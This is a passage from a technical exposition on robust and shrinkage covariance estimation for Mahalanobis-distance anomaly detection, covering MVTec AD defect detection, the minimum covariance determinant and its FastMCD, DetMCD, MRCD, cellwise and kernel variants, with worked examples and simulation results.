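Nonlinear shrinkage can reduce error much more than linear shrinkage does. In the 2012 simulations, Ledoit and Wolf used 100 features and 300 samples, with 20% of the true eigenvalues equal to 1, 40% equal to 3 and 40% equal to 10. Linear shrinkage achieved 68% of the error reduction that perfectly corrected eigenvalues would bring, and nonlinear shrinkage achieved 98%. With 200 features, 600 samples and a loss function taken from portfolio selection, linear shrinkage achieved 50% and the 2020 formula achieved 97%. The formula took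 3 milliseconds, while the search took more than 2 seconds, and it handled 10,000 features in under two minutes.

Clustered eigenvalues like these are a hard case for linear shrinkage. With eight smoother distributions, Ledoit and Wolf found that linear shrinkage alone achieved between 83% and 99% of the possible reduction. Nonlinear shrinkage also helps when one factor dominates the data, because linear shrinkage then corrects the largest eigenvalue too much and the others too little. None of these simulations measured novelty detection.

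In the 50-feature example with 500 samples, the ideal nonlinear correction gives the tight directions a variance of about 0.105, while linear shrinkage gives 0.20. The point (2, −2) therefore gets a D² of about 76 instead of 40. With 25 samples, D² rises only from about 11 to about 16. Half of the sample eigenvalues are zero in that case, and nonlinear shrinkage has to give them all the same value, about 0.44, because nothing in the data distinguishes their directions.

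### Finding defects with a few hundred images

MVTec AD, a standard test for industrial inspection, has 15 categories of objects and textures, with about 240 defect-free training images in each. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof took features from EfficientNet-B4, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and fitted one Gaussian per category with the Ledoit–Wolf estimate. Their best layer has 272 features, more than there are images in a typical category. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for that layer:

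| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 82.9 |
| Variances only | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis, all 272 features | 96.7 |
| Leading components with 99% of the variance | 93.4 |
| Leading components with 95% of the variance | 87.1 |
| Trailing components with 1% of the variance | 96.1 |
| Trailing components with 0.01% of the variance | 89.6 |

Including the correlations added more than 11 points here, but made almost no difference in the chatbot tests of Talur and colleagues. Discarding the last 1% of the variance lowered the score by 3.3 points, while keeping only that 1% lowered it by 0.6. The method in the last row used 16 features on average and outperformed the leading components with 95% of the variance. A detector for subtle defects should therefore not discard the components with the least variance, as truncation usually does.

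The ranking was much better than the thresholds. With a smaller network, a chi-squared threshold meant to flag 0.3% of normal images flagged 99.8% of them. After Rippel and colleagues enlarged the training set with altered copies of its images, the threshold still flagged 13.5%.

*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) used the same data set to locate defects within an image. It divides the image into a grid and fits a separate Gaussian at each position, using 448 features from three layers of a pretrained network. With about 240 images, at least 200 eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix at each position are zero, so the method adds 0.01 to the matrix's diagonal. Each patch of a new image gets its own Mahalanobis distance, and the largest distance is the image's score. Because each Gaussian belongs to a fixed position, the method works best when the objects are aligned the same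 way in every image.

The pixel-level AUROC was 97.1%. Scoring the three layers separately and adding the results gave 96.0%, so the correlations between layers helped a little. Defard and colleagues also tried using fewer features. The AUROC fell to 93.5% with the 100 leading principal components, but was still 96.7% with 100 features picked at random. Random selection doesn't favour high variance, and S is usually invertible with 100 features and 240 images. *Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection* (Liu and Fokoué, 2015) also fits covariance matrices to random subsets of features, usually with at most a fifth as many features as samples. A detector that uses only a subset misses any broken relationship involving a feature outside it.

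Later detectors have outperformed these 2020 results, but the approach is still in use. *Visual Anomaly Detection for Reliable Robotic Implantation of Flexible Microelectrode Array* (2025) describes a robot that implants flexible electrodes and checks camera images at several stages. Like PaDiM, its detector fits a Gaussian at each image location, adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance, and scores the image by the largest Mahalanobis distance.

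### Choosing by sample size and expected deviation

The earlier shift test, which moves a normal point by six true standard deviations, puts the methods on one scale. The table again gives the rise in D² in standard deviations of the normal scores. The figures are approximate and assume 50 features and 500 samples, so p/n is 0.1:

| Method | Shift along a tight direction | Shift along a loose direction |
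|---|---|---|
| True Σ | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| S | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Linear shrinkage | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear shrinkage (ideal) | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 25 leading components | 0 | 5.0 |
| 25 leading components and residual | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Variances only | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Three factors (most pairs) | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Graphical lasso, κ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The crude methods are the most sensitive when the expected novelty is an exaggerated form of normal variation, because they give little or no weight to the low-variance directions, which would only add noise. They are nearly useless when the expected novelty is a broken relationship between features, and in that case it is hard to do better than S itself at this sample size.

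At p/n = 0.5, S drops to about 2.5 in both columns. Ideal nonlinear shrinkage gives roughly 2.4 along a tight direction and 4 along a loose one, so it is the better choice for a user who doesn't know which to expect.

With 25 samples, p/n is 2. Along a tight direction, even ideal nonlinear shrinkage reaches only about 0.5, compared with 0.4 for linear shrinkage and 0.3 for variances only. Re-estimating the right 25 correlations after the graphical lasso gives about 3.4. When features outnumber samples, knowing which features belong together therefore helps far more than correcting the eigenvalues better. Without that knowledge, the detector can find a broken relationship only if the deviation is very large compared with the normal variation, as many defects in MVTec AD seem to be.

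## Outliers in the reference data and the minimum covariance determinant

The detectors described so far learn what is normal from the reference data, so they work well only if those data are normal. Reference data often include faulty readings or mislabelled samples. These outliers shift the mean and inflate the covariance matrix, and the detector may then accept both the outliers and new inputs that resemble them. The usual remedy is to estimate the mean and covariance matrix from the most tightly packed part of the data.

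### Masking

The seven values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 and 21 of a single feature have a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 9.1, so 21 lies only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and no usual cutoff would flag it. The five values from 0 to 4 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so 21 lies 12 of these smaller standard deviations from their mean.

This effect, called masking, occurs when outliers in the reference data distort the estimated mean and covariance so much that the outliers no longer look distant. Masking also makes a detector miss new anomalies. A new value of 12 is far from all seven values, but it lies only half a standard deviation from their mean.

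Leaving out one value at a time does not reveal the problem. The six values other than 21 still include 20, which raises their mean to 5 and their standard deviation to 7.5, so 21 lies only 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. Outliers can also cause the opposite error, swamping, by pulling the mean and covariance so far towards themselves that normal points look distant.

Collecting more data does not cure masking if the share of outliers stays the same. Suppose k of the n samples lie at one distant place. The argument that limited the D² of a single fitted point to (n − 1)²/n then shows that the D² of each of these outliers is at most

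(n − 1)(n − k)/(nk).

If a tight group of outliers makes up a fraction ε of the reference data, its squared Mahalanobis distance is limited to about (1 − ε)/ε, however far away the group is. With 10% outliers the limit is 9, which is below the 97.5% chi-squared cutoff of 9.35 for three features. With 50 features the cutoff is 71.4, and a group that makes up as little as 1.4% of the data escapes detection.

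*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes a Philips factory that made thin metal parts for television sets. Engineers measured nine characteristics of the first 677 parts from a new production line. The ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed only a few isolated outliers. Robust distances, computed with the method described below, showed that parts 491 to 565 all deviated strongly and that something had also changed after the first 100 parts. If those 75 parts had been identical, their ordinary D² could not have exceeded 8, which is below the cutoff of 19.

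Finding the outliers and finding a fit that is robust to them are essentially the same problem, since solving one solves the other. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst prefer to start with the fit, because finding enough good points is easier than finding all the outliers.

### The subset with the smallest determinant

Peter Rousseeuw introduced the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator in 1984. Given n samples, the user chooses a number h between n/2 and n. The estimator finds the subset of h samples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and uses the mean and covariance matrix of that subset as its estimates.

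The determinant of the covariance matrix measures the squared volume of the data cloud, as in Wilks's outlier test. It is the product of the variances along the eigenvectors, so a small determinant means the samples are tightly packed after accounting for correlation. Samples that break a correlation raise the determinant even when each of their values is within range.

With one feature, the determinant is just the variance, and only runs of h neighbouring values can have the smallest variance. For the seven values and h = 5, the estimator selects the run from 0 to 4, which has a variance of 2.5. The other two runs, 1 to 20 and 2 to 21, have variances of 62.5 and 92.5.

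The most central h samples vary less than the whole population does, even when there are no outliers. The raw MCD estimate therefore multiplies the subset's covariance matrix by a consistency factor, which makes it correct for large samples of Gaussian data. The factor is

(h/n) / F(q),

where q is the value below which a fraction h/n of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom lies, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with p + 2 degrees of freedom. For two features and h = n/2 it is about 3.3. For the seven values it is about 3.1, which raises the standard deviation from 1.6 to 2.8 and brings 21 down from 12 to 6.9 standard deviations from the centre.

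Most software then adds a reweighting step. It computes D² for all n samples from the raw estimate, keeps every sample below the 97.5% chi-squared cutoff, and recalculates the mean and covariance matrix from those samples with a smaller consistency factor. This recovers normal samples that were not among the chosen h. In the small example, the step keeps the same five values, and 21 is then about 11 standard deviations from the mean.

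### FastMCD and the concentration step

Checking every subset is feasible only for tiny data sets. Hardin and Rocke count 184,756 subsets containing half the data for 20 samples and about 10²⁹ for 100. The MCD came into wide use only after 1999, when Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published an approximate algorithm called FastMCD.

Its core is the concentration step, or C-step, which improves any given subset of h samples:

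1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the subset.
2. Use them to compute D² for all n samples.
3. Take the h samples with the smallest D² as the new subset.

The new subset never has a larger determinant than the old one. Let m₁ and S₁ be the mean and covariance matrix of the old subset. We divide by h when computing covariance matrices, which does not affect the comparison. The D² values computed from m₁ and S₁ then average exactly p over the old subset. The new subset has the h smallest of these values, so they average at most p over it. Let A be the average of (x − m₁)(x − m₁)ᵀ over the new subset. The average D² of the new subset is the trace of S₁⁻¹A, so the p eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹A average at most 1. The product of positive numbers that average at most 1 is also at most 1, so the determinant of A is no larger than that of S₁. A measures the spread of the new subset around the old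 mean, and measuring it around the subset's own mean instead cannot increase the determinant.

There are finitely many subsets, so repeated C-steps eventually stop changing the determinant. They may stop at a subset that isn't the best one, so FastMCD tries many random starts. Each start uses p + 1 samples, the fewest that can give an invertible covariance matrix. If the matrix is still singular, the algorithm adds more samples. The h samples closest to this group form the first subset.

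Small starting subsets are much more likely to be free of outliers. Suppose that 30 of 100 samples are outliers and there are 10 features. About one in 65 random subsets of 11 samples contains no outliers, compared with about one in 10¹⁴ random subsets of 55.

The algorithm can still reach the right answer when its starting draw includes outliers. In the small example, suppose it draws 1 and 20, whose mean is 10.5. The five values closest to 10.5 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, which have a variance of 62.5 and a mean of 6. The five values closest to 6 are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the variance drops to 2.5.

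To save time, FastMCD at first applies only two C-steps to each start. By then, the starts that will lead to the best subset usually have a fairly small determinant. The algorithm keeps the ten subsets with the smallest determinants, continues the C-steps on these until they converge, and returns the best. For large n, it also splits the data into parts to avoid computing all n distances at every step.

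The default number of starts is 500. De Ketelaere, Hubert and colleagues warn in *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2020) that this is too few when there are more than 10 features and many outliers, whatever the sample size. With 20 features and 40% outliers, for example, about one start in 46,000 is free of outliers.

### DetMCD

Because FastMCD draws its starts at random, two runs on the same data can give different results unless the software fixes the random seed. DetMCD, published in 2012, replaces the random starts with six fixed ones. It first standardizes each feature with its median and a robust measure of spread, and then makes six rough estimates of the covariance or correlation matrix:

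- Three estimates limit the effect of extreme values in each feature and then compute ordinary correlations. One applies the hyperbolic tangent, one replaces the values with their ranks, and one converts the ranks to the values expected from a Gaussian distribution.
- The fourth scales every sample to length 1, so that only its direction from the centre counts.
- The fifth uses only the half of the samples closest to the centre.
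- The sixth combines robust estimates for pairs of features.

The eigenvalues of these matrices can be very inaccurate, so DetMCD keeps the eigenvectors and re-estimates the variance along each one with a robust measure. It then finds the half of the samples closest to the centre, uses their mean and covariance matrix to select the h closest samples, and applies C-steps until they converge. The best of the six results goes through the usual reweighting step.

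DetMCD is faster than FastMCD, and the order of the samples does not affect its result. Hubert and colleagues add that it is less sensitive to outliers concentrated at one point, and that a user can quickly repeat the calculation for many values of h because only the last part depends on h. However, mixing the features, for instance by recording sums and differences, can change the result slightly.

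De Ketelaere and colleagues made the method fast enough for industrial machines that produce thousands of measurements per second. Their version uses only two starting estimates, updates the covariance matrix at each C-step instead of recomputing it, and divides the work among several processors. They applied it to food sorting, where they kept the 97.5% cutoff because missing a piece of foreign material is worse than throwing away some clean food.

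### Breakdown value and efficiency

The breakdown value is the smallest fraction of the data that, if replaced by arbitrary values, can make an estimate useless. For a covariance matrix, "useless" means that the largest eigenvalue can grow without limit or the smallest can come arbitrarily close to zero. One bad sample is enough to ruin the ordinary mean and covariance matrix. For continuous data, the breakdown value of the MCD is

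min(n − h + 1, h − p)/n.

The first term is the number of outliers needed to force at least one into every subset of h samples. The second is the number needed to complete a subset whose samples all lie in a plane, which makes the covariance matrix singular. The best choice of h is (n + p + 1)/2, rounded down. With 100 samples and 10 features, h is 55 and the breakdown value is 45%. With 50 features, the breakdown value falls to 25%.

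The MCD is affine equivariant, so its distances, like the ordinary ones, don't change when x is replaced with Ax + b for any invertible matrix A. This replacement multiplies the determinant of every subset's covariance matrix by the square of the determinant of A, so the same subset still has the smallest determinant. No affine equivariant estimator can have a breakdown value above 50%, and Hardin and Rocke note that many older robust ones break down when the share of outliers exceeds 1/(p + 1), which is about 2% for 50 features.

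The price of a high breakdown value is lower precision when the data are clean. Hubert and colleagues report the efficiency of the estimated variances for large Gaussian samples:

| Estimator | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Raw MCD, h = n/2 | 6% | 20.5% |
| Raw MCD, h = 0.75n | 26.2% | 45.9% |
| Reweighted MCD, h = n/2 | 45.5% | 82% |

An efficiency of 6% means that 1,000 samples give variances about as precise as the ordinary estimate from 60. With 10 features, reweighting recovers most of this loss, and it does not lower the breakdown value. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst typically use h = 0.75n, which resists up to 25% outliers. They consider this robust enough for most applications, citing an earlier estimate that 10% outliers is quite common. With 10 features and reweighting, this choice of h has an efficiency of 94% for the mean and 88% for the covariance matrix.

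### The wine data

Hubert and colleagues illustrate the MCD with measurements of 13 constituents in 59 Italian wines of one type. Using only malic acid and proline, they found three mild outliers with the ordinary distances and eight clear ones with the robust distances. The outliers had also created a false relationship between the two constituents, whose ordinary correlation was −0.37 but whose robust correlation was 0.10. With all 13 constituents, the ordinary distances flagged no wines, while the robust distances showed seven clear outliers and a few mild ones.

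The result for two features is more reliable than the one for 13, which would require 65 wines under Hubert and colleagues' own rule of at least five samples per feature. The seven clear outliers are probably real, but the mild ones may be false alarms, because the usual cutoff also flags many normal points when there are so few samples.

### Cutoffs for robust distances

Most software compares robust distances with the chi-squared distribution. This is correct in the limit of very large samples, but the convergence is slow. Hardin and Rocke simulated clean Gaussian data and computed the raw MCD with h at about half the samples. The table gives the percentage of points flagged with 10 features when the intended rate was 5%:

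| Samples | Chi-squared | F, large-sample formula | F, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.9 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The error is larger when the user asks whether the data contain any outliers at all. Green and Martin (2017), in *An Extension of a Method of Hardin and Rocke*, cite simulations with 10 features and small samples in which chi-squared cutoffs produced false alarms 50 to 100 times as often as they should have.

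The last two columns of the table use Hardin and Rocke's remedy. Distant points almost never belong to the chosen subset, so they are nearly independent of the estimates, much like new points. If the corrected MCD matrix is about as precise as an ordinary covariance matrix with m degrees of freedom, the D² of these points approximately follows

(pm/(m − p + 1)) × F(p, m − p + 1).

The value of m is 2/v², where v is the standard deviation of the estimated variances across clean data sets, divided by their mean. Hardin and Rocke calculate v either from a formula for large samples or by simulation. With few samples, both methods flag too few points and so miss some outliers, but simulation comes much closer to the intended rate.

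Hardin and Rocke designed their later shortcut for estimating m with h near n/2 in mind. Green and Martin found it unreliable when the sample was smaller than about 250 or h was at least 90% of n. Both conditions are common in finance, where analysts often have few observations and want to trim only the extreme ones. Green and Martin therefore derived a correction that covers a wider range of sample sizes and values of h.

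None of these distributions is needed to judge new inputs if the threshold comes from held-out normal data with few outliers.

### How many samples to trust

Robust estimation requires extra samples. The subset must contain more than p samples for its covariance matrix to be invertible, so n should be more than 2p, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than 5p to avoid excessive noise. For 50 features, that means more than 250 samples. At 250, the most robust choice of h is 150, so the raw estimate uses only three samples per feature. When p exceeds h, the MCD needs regularization.

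Choosing h requires guessing the number of outliers. If h is too small, the estimate leaves out normal samples it could have used. If h is larger than the number of normal samples, every subset contains outliers and masking can return. Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, simulated 2,000 samples with 200 features, 30% of them outliers clustered near one point. With h at 75% of the data, the estimated mean was off by 113 on average, even after reweighting. With h chosen by their own method, it was off by 0.26. When the outliers lay in random directions, reweighting removed them and the larger h did little harm.

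Their method increases h step by step and records the smallest D² among the samples outside the subset. This number rises while the subset adds normal samples and drops once the subset includes outliers, because the outliers inflate the covariance matrix. The method chooses h at the first clear peak. For the seven values in the small example, the smallest D² before any correction is 3.8 for h = 4, 130 for h = 5 and 4.6 for h = 6, so the peak is at 5. In the simulations, the method chose 89% of the data on average when 10% were outliers, and 70% when 30% were outliers.

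Li and Jin also show that the choice of h still matters after reweighting. For 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes with six measurements each, the two usual choices of h led to final sets of 79 and 82 notes, and the adaptive choice led to 85. Nobody knows which of these notes are true outliers, so the example shows only that the final set depends on h. These results come from a fast approximation to the MCD, which ranks samples by how central they are in many random projections.

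### Minorities that are valid data

The MCD describes the majority of the data, and a minority far from it may still be valid. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst describe a sky survey in which astronomers recorded the brightness, area and other properties of light sources. After objects with physically impossible measurements were removed, 132,402 remained. The ordinary distances on six features looked like those of a single Gaussian population. The robust distances separated a majority below the cutoff, mainly stars, from a second group between 8 and 16 standard deviations out, mainly galaxies.

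The robust fit revealed a real structure that the ordinary fit had hidden. But a novelty detector built on the robust fit would flag nearly every galaxy, which is wrong if galaxies are part of normal operation. An analyst should therefore examine the samples that the MCD leaves out before discarding them. If those samples are valid, they need their own mean and covariance matrix. Trimming is safest when there is independent reason to think the distant samples are errors.

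### Single bad values and ordered categories

The MCD keeps or discards whole samples, so it works poorly when errors affect single values. If each of 50 features has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 64% of the samples contain at least one error, so any subset of half the data includes some errors. *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator* (2022) adapts the method to handle outliers in individual cells of the data table.

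The MCD also requires numerical features. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (Costa and Hennig, 2026) extends it to ordinal features, which have ordered categories but no measurable distance between them, such as a rating from "poor" to "excellent". The method treats each category as a range of values of a hidden Gaussian variable and sets the limits of each range from the share of samples in each category. It then estimates the correlations between the hidden variables and the continuous features within each subset. To compute D², it replaces each hidden value with its expected value given all of that sample's recorded features.

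A subset may contain only one category of some feature and so carry no information about that feature's correlations. Costa and Hennig therefore recommend an h of at least 0.75n and mix the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, as in shrinkage. This mixing makes their estimator lose affine equivariance. The weight on the identity can also change from step to step, so a C-step may increase the determinant. The algorithm keeps the best subset so far and stops after a set number of steps without improvement, for example ten.

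They prove that if fewer than n − h samples are replaced by arbitrary ones, the detector will still flag any sufficiently extreme outlier among the replacements. Such an outlier must have an extreme value on a continuous feature, because the hidden values behind the categories are bounded.

In simulations with 500 samples, four continuous features and three ordinal ones, the method found every outlier when the outliers formed a single shifted group. When they came from a heavy-tailed distribution and many lay just beyond the cutoff, it found between 74% and slightly over 90% of them. In clean data, it flagged on average fewer than one sample per two data sets. The simulations favour the method, though, because their ordinal categories came from hidden Gaussian variables.

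Costa and Hennig also applied it to 4,614 Airbnb listings in London, with seven continuous and nine ordinal features, and it flagged 98. The most extreme was a private room for two people that cost almost 13,000 euros for two nights and had mediocre ratings. Others had odd combinations of features, such as an entire home for three people with no bedrooms, and flats with the highest cleanliness rating but the lowest guest satisfaction. Of the 98, 43 were in Greenwich. Costa and Hennig attribute this mostly to its location, farther east than the other boroughs in the data, but they also found that low satisfaction despite high cleanliness was particularly evident there.

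## Robust estimation with more features than samples

The MCD requires the subset size h to be larger than the number of features p. If it is not, the covariance matrix of every subset is singular, so every determinant is zero and the MCD cannot distinguish subsets with outliers from those without. This rules out the MCD for many data sets in chemistry and genetics, where a few dozen or a few hundred samples may each have thousands of features.

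### A regularized determinant

Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2018), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, combine the MCD with shrinkage. Their estimator, the MRCD, first standardizes each feature with its median and a robust measure of spread. For each subset H of h samples, it then forms

K(H) = ρT + (1 − ρ)cS(H),

where S(H) is the covariance matrix of the subset, c is the MCD's consistency factor, and T is an invertible target, usually the identity matrix. The MRCD selects the subset whose K(H) has the smallest determinant. It uses this K(H), converted back to the original units, as its covariance estimate. If ρ is above zero, K(H) is invertible and the subsets no longer tie.

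In Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, the weight on the target minimizes the expected squared error. Boudt and colleagues instead choose the smallest ρ that keeps the condition number of the matrix, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, at or below 50. With the identity as target, this means

(ρ + (1 − ρ)λ_max) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)λ_min) ≤ 50,

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of cS(H). If the ratio is below 50 without any shrinkage, ρ is zero and the method reduces to the MCD. If h is no larger than p, λ_min is zero and the rule gives ρ = λ_max/(49 + λ_max). A largest eigenvalue of 10, for example, leads to a ρ of 0.17.

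The limit of 50 also affects very strong correlations, regardless of the number of samples. Two standardized features with a correlation of 0.99 have variances of 1.99 and 0.01 along their principal axes, a ratio of 199. The rule then sets ρ to about 0.03, which raises the smaller variance to 0.039 and lowers the D² of the point (2, −2) from 800 to about 200. That point is still easy to detect, but a smaller departure from the correlation might not be.

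### Finding the subset

The search begins with the six deterministic starts of DetMCD, because FastMCD's small random subsets would not give invertible matrices. Each start has its own smallest acceptable ρ, but determinants are comparable only if all the subsets use the same ρ. The algorithm sets this common ρ to the largest of the six values if that is at most 0.1. Otherwise it uses their median or 0.1, whichever is larger, so that a start with many outliers cannot raise ρ for all the others. It then applies concentration steps to every start whose own ρ is no larger than the common value, and keeps the result with the smallest determinant.

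A concentration step works as before, except that it computes D² with K(H) instead of the subset's own covariance matrix. Boudt and colleagues prove that the step still never increases the determinant. Their proof adds p + 1 artificial points with covariance matrix T to the subset and weights them so that K(H) becomes the ordinary covariance matrix of the enlarged set. The artificial points stay the same when the subset changes, so the argument for the ordinary concentration step still applies.

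Inverting a p by p matrix at every step would be slow for large p. Let Z be the table of the subset's deviations from its mean, with h rows and p columns, and let a = (1 − ρ)c/(h − 1). With the identity as target, K(H) is ρI + aZᵀZ, and a standard identity gives

K(H)⁻¹ = (1/ρ)I − (a/ρ²)Zᵀ(I + (a/ρ)ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z.

The only matrix left to invert is I + (a/ρ)ZZᵀ, which is h by h. With 2,000 features and a subset of h = 75 samples, the computer inverts a 75 by 75 matrix instead of a 2,000 by 2,000 one.

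### Giving up affine equivariance

When the target is the identity, the smallest eigenvalue of K(H) is at least ρ, so outliers cannot make the matrix for the standardized data singular, however many there are. Boudt and colleagues describe this as a breakdown value of 100% against "implosion", the collapse of an eigenvalue to zero. The limit for affine equivariant estimators is 50%. These estimators have no fixed scale for judging whether a variance is too small, because recoding the features can make any variance arbitrarily small. The identity target provides that scale, but as with any shrinkage towards the identity, it makes D² depend on how the analyst records the features.

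This protection does not extend to outliers that inflate the covariance matrix. To resist those, the subset must leave out all the outliers, so their number cannot exceed n − h. Schreurs, Vranckx and colleagues (2020), in *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD*, note that nobody can formally prove a breakdown value for the approximate algorithms that software uses to compute these estimators, such as FastMCD and the MRCD algorithm, although simulations suggest that they are highly robust.

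### Simulations and gasoline spectra

Boudt and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with up to 400 features and placed the outliers along the direction with the smallest variance, where they are hardest to detect. The table gives the average squared error per entry of the covariance matrix for 200 samples and 400 features, with outliers at a distance of 50 from the mean:

| Estimator | No outliers | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
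|---|---|---|---|
| MRCD, h = n/2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| MRCD, h = 0.75n | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| MRCD, h = n | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| MCD with graphical lasso, h = n/2 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 0.0036 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 0.0007 | 3.0 | 14.7 |

Outliers hardly affected the MRCD as long as h was no larger than the number of clean samples, but the estimator failed when h was larger. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage was the most accurate on clean data but by far the least accurate when there were outliers.

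The fourth row shows an older method that applies the graphical lasso to each subset. It had a lower squared error than the MRCD here, but it is slow, and it was less accurate than the MRCD with 800 samples and 100 features. In that larger sample, the MRCD also estimated the inverse covariance matrix better than Ledoit–Wolf when there were no outliers. With h = n, its squared error per entry was 0.09, compared with 0.37 for Ledoit–Wolf. This is probably because its average ρ was only 0.03, so it preserved more of the small variances that matter most for D².

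A very high ρ may mean that h is too large. In the simulations with 400 features and 20% outliers, the average ρ was 0.07 for h = 0.75n but 0.85 for h = n. Outliers in the subset inflate the largest eigenvalue, and the rule then applies more shrinkage.

The chemistry example has 39 gasoline samples, each with its infrared absorption at 226 wavelengths. Six of the samples contain added ethanol. Boudt and colleagues computed the MRCD for a range of values of h, which took 12 seconds in total. Both the determinant and the estimated matrix changed sharply at h = 34, so they chose h = 33, the number of samples without ethanol. The resulting ρ was 0.11, and the robust distances of the six ethanol samples were clearly larger than those of the other samples.

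Setting a cutoff is harder when the outliers are less obvious. Boudt and colleagues found that neither the chi-squared nor the F distribution fits the MRCD distances well when p is large relative to n. Held-out data, the usual alternative, are scarce in such cases.

### When single entries are wrong

Like the MCD, the MRCD keeps or discards whole samples, so it also fails when errors are scattered across single entries, and the problem gets worse with more features. If each entry is independently wrong with probability ε, a sample with p features contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵖ. With 1% of entries wrong, about 63% of samples contain an error when there are 100 features, and about 98% when there are 400.

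*Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) shows that changing only about 1/p of the entries in each column, where p is the number of features, can make any affine equivariant covariance estimate singular. With two features, changing one value is enough to move a point onto a given slanted line. With 100 features, changing one entry per sample can move every sample onto a common plane, and if the changes are spread evenly over the features, they affect only 1% of each column.

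Jakob Raymaekers and Peter Rousseeuw designed the cellwise MCD, or cellMCD, for such data. As they explain in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*, the method selects trusted entries instead of trusted samples. For sample i, let Σᵢ be the part of the covariance matrix that belongs to its pᵢ trusted features, and let Dᵢ² be its squared distance computed from those features alone. The method minimizes the sum of

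ln|Σᵢ| + Dᵢ² + pᵢ ln(2π)

over all samples, plus a penalty for every entry it flags. Without the penalty, it would flag too many.

In each concentration step, the algorithm first predicts every entry from the trusted entries of the same sample, and normally flags entries that lie more than 2.57 conditional standard deviations from their predictions. It then updates the mean and covariance matrix, treating the flagged entries as missing. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw prove that concentration steps never increase the total.

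CellMCD needs at least 75% trusted entries in every column. With only half, two features might have no sample in which both entries are trusted, which would make it impossible to estimate their covariance. The method also needs a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue and at least five samples per feature, so it handles scattered errors but not a shortage of samples. More recently, *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* (2025) proposed a regularized estimator meant to handle both. This estimator also resists outlying samples.

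Raymaekers and Rousseeuw applied cellMCD to 11 features of 295 cars from the website of the television programme *Top Gear*. The listed power of the Chevrolet Volt, 86 horsepower, was more than eight standard deviations below the prediction from the car's other features. The true figure was 149. The Peugeot 107 had a listed weight of 210 kg, while the method predicted 757 kg and the true weight is 800 kg. An ordinary robust distance might also have flagged these cars, but it would not have shown which number was wrong.

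The results depend on the choice of features. The point (10, 0, 0, 0) has one suspicious entry, but rotating the axes can turn it into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has four. This dependence is reasonable for physical measurements, where each column can have its own faults, but less natural for features whose axes have no separate meaning.

### Data that are not elliptical

The MRCD assumes that the clean data are roughly elliptical. Schreurs and colleagues relax this assumption with a kernel, as the kernel versions of the Mahalanobis distance do. The kernel k(x, y) is the inner product of samples x and y in an enlarged feature space. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones.

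Their kernel MRCD method can apply the MRCD in that space because the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are proportional to those of the h by h matrix of centred kernel values. Minimizing the regularized determinant of the kernel matrix is therefore equivalent to minimizing that of the covariance matrix. The distances can also be computed from kernel values alone, using the same identity that shortens the MRCD's matrix inversion. Schreurs and colleagues replace the six starts of DetMCD with four that work with kernels. One of these ranks the samples by their distance from the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples.

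With the plain inner product as its kernel, the method is a faster version of the MRCD for data with many more features than samples. Other kernels let it follow curved data or compare texts, such as emails, by the strings of letters they share. *Kernel Outlier Detection* (2025) objects that the method still assumes an elliptical distribution in the enlarged space, where this assumption is difficult to check.

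### Robust principal components

Another approach is to reduce the number of features first. ROBPCA (2005) finds q principal components that outliers do not distort. It then computes each sample's score distance within the space of these components and its orthogonal distance to that space. These distances are the robust counterparts of the T² and Q statistics used in industrial monitoring.

The two distances have separate cutoffs. The squared score distance approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The orthogonal distance raised to the power 2/3 is approximately Gaussian, so ROBPCA estimates the mean and standard deviation of the transformed distances with a one-dimensional MCD. It then adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean and raises the result to the power 3/2 to get the cutoff.

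### Choosing h by stability

ROBPCA requires a choice of q as well as h. Heng, Shen and Lange (2024), in *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem*, choose these numbers by checking whether the same samples remain outliers when the data change slightly. For each candidate h, they draw two bootstrap samples (random draws from the data with replacement) and fit the MCD to each. Each fit then labels the n − h most distant original samples as outliers. The instability is the share of samples that the two fits label differently, divided by 2(h/n)(1 − h/n), the share expected from random labels. Heng and colleagues average a logarithm of this ratio over many pairs of bootstrap samples.

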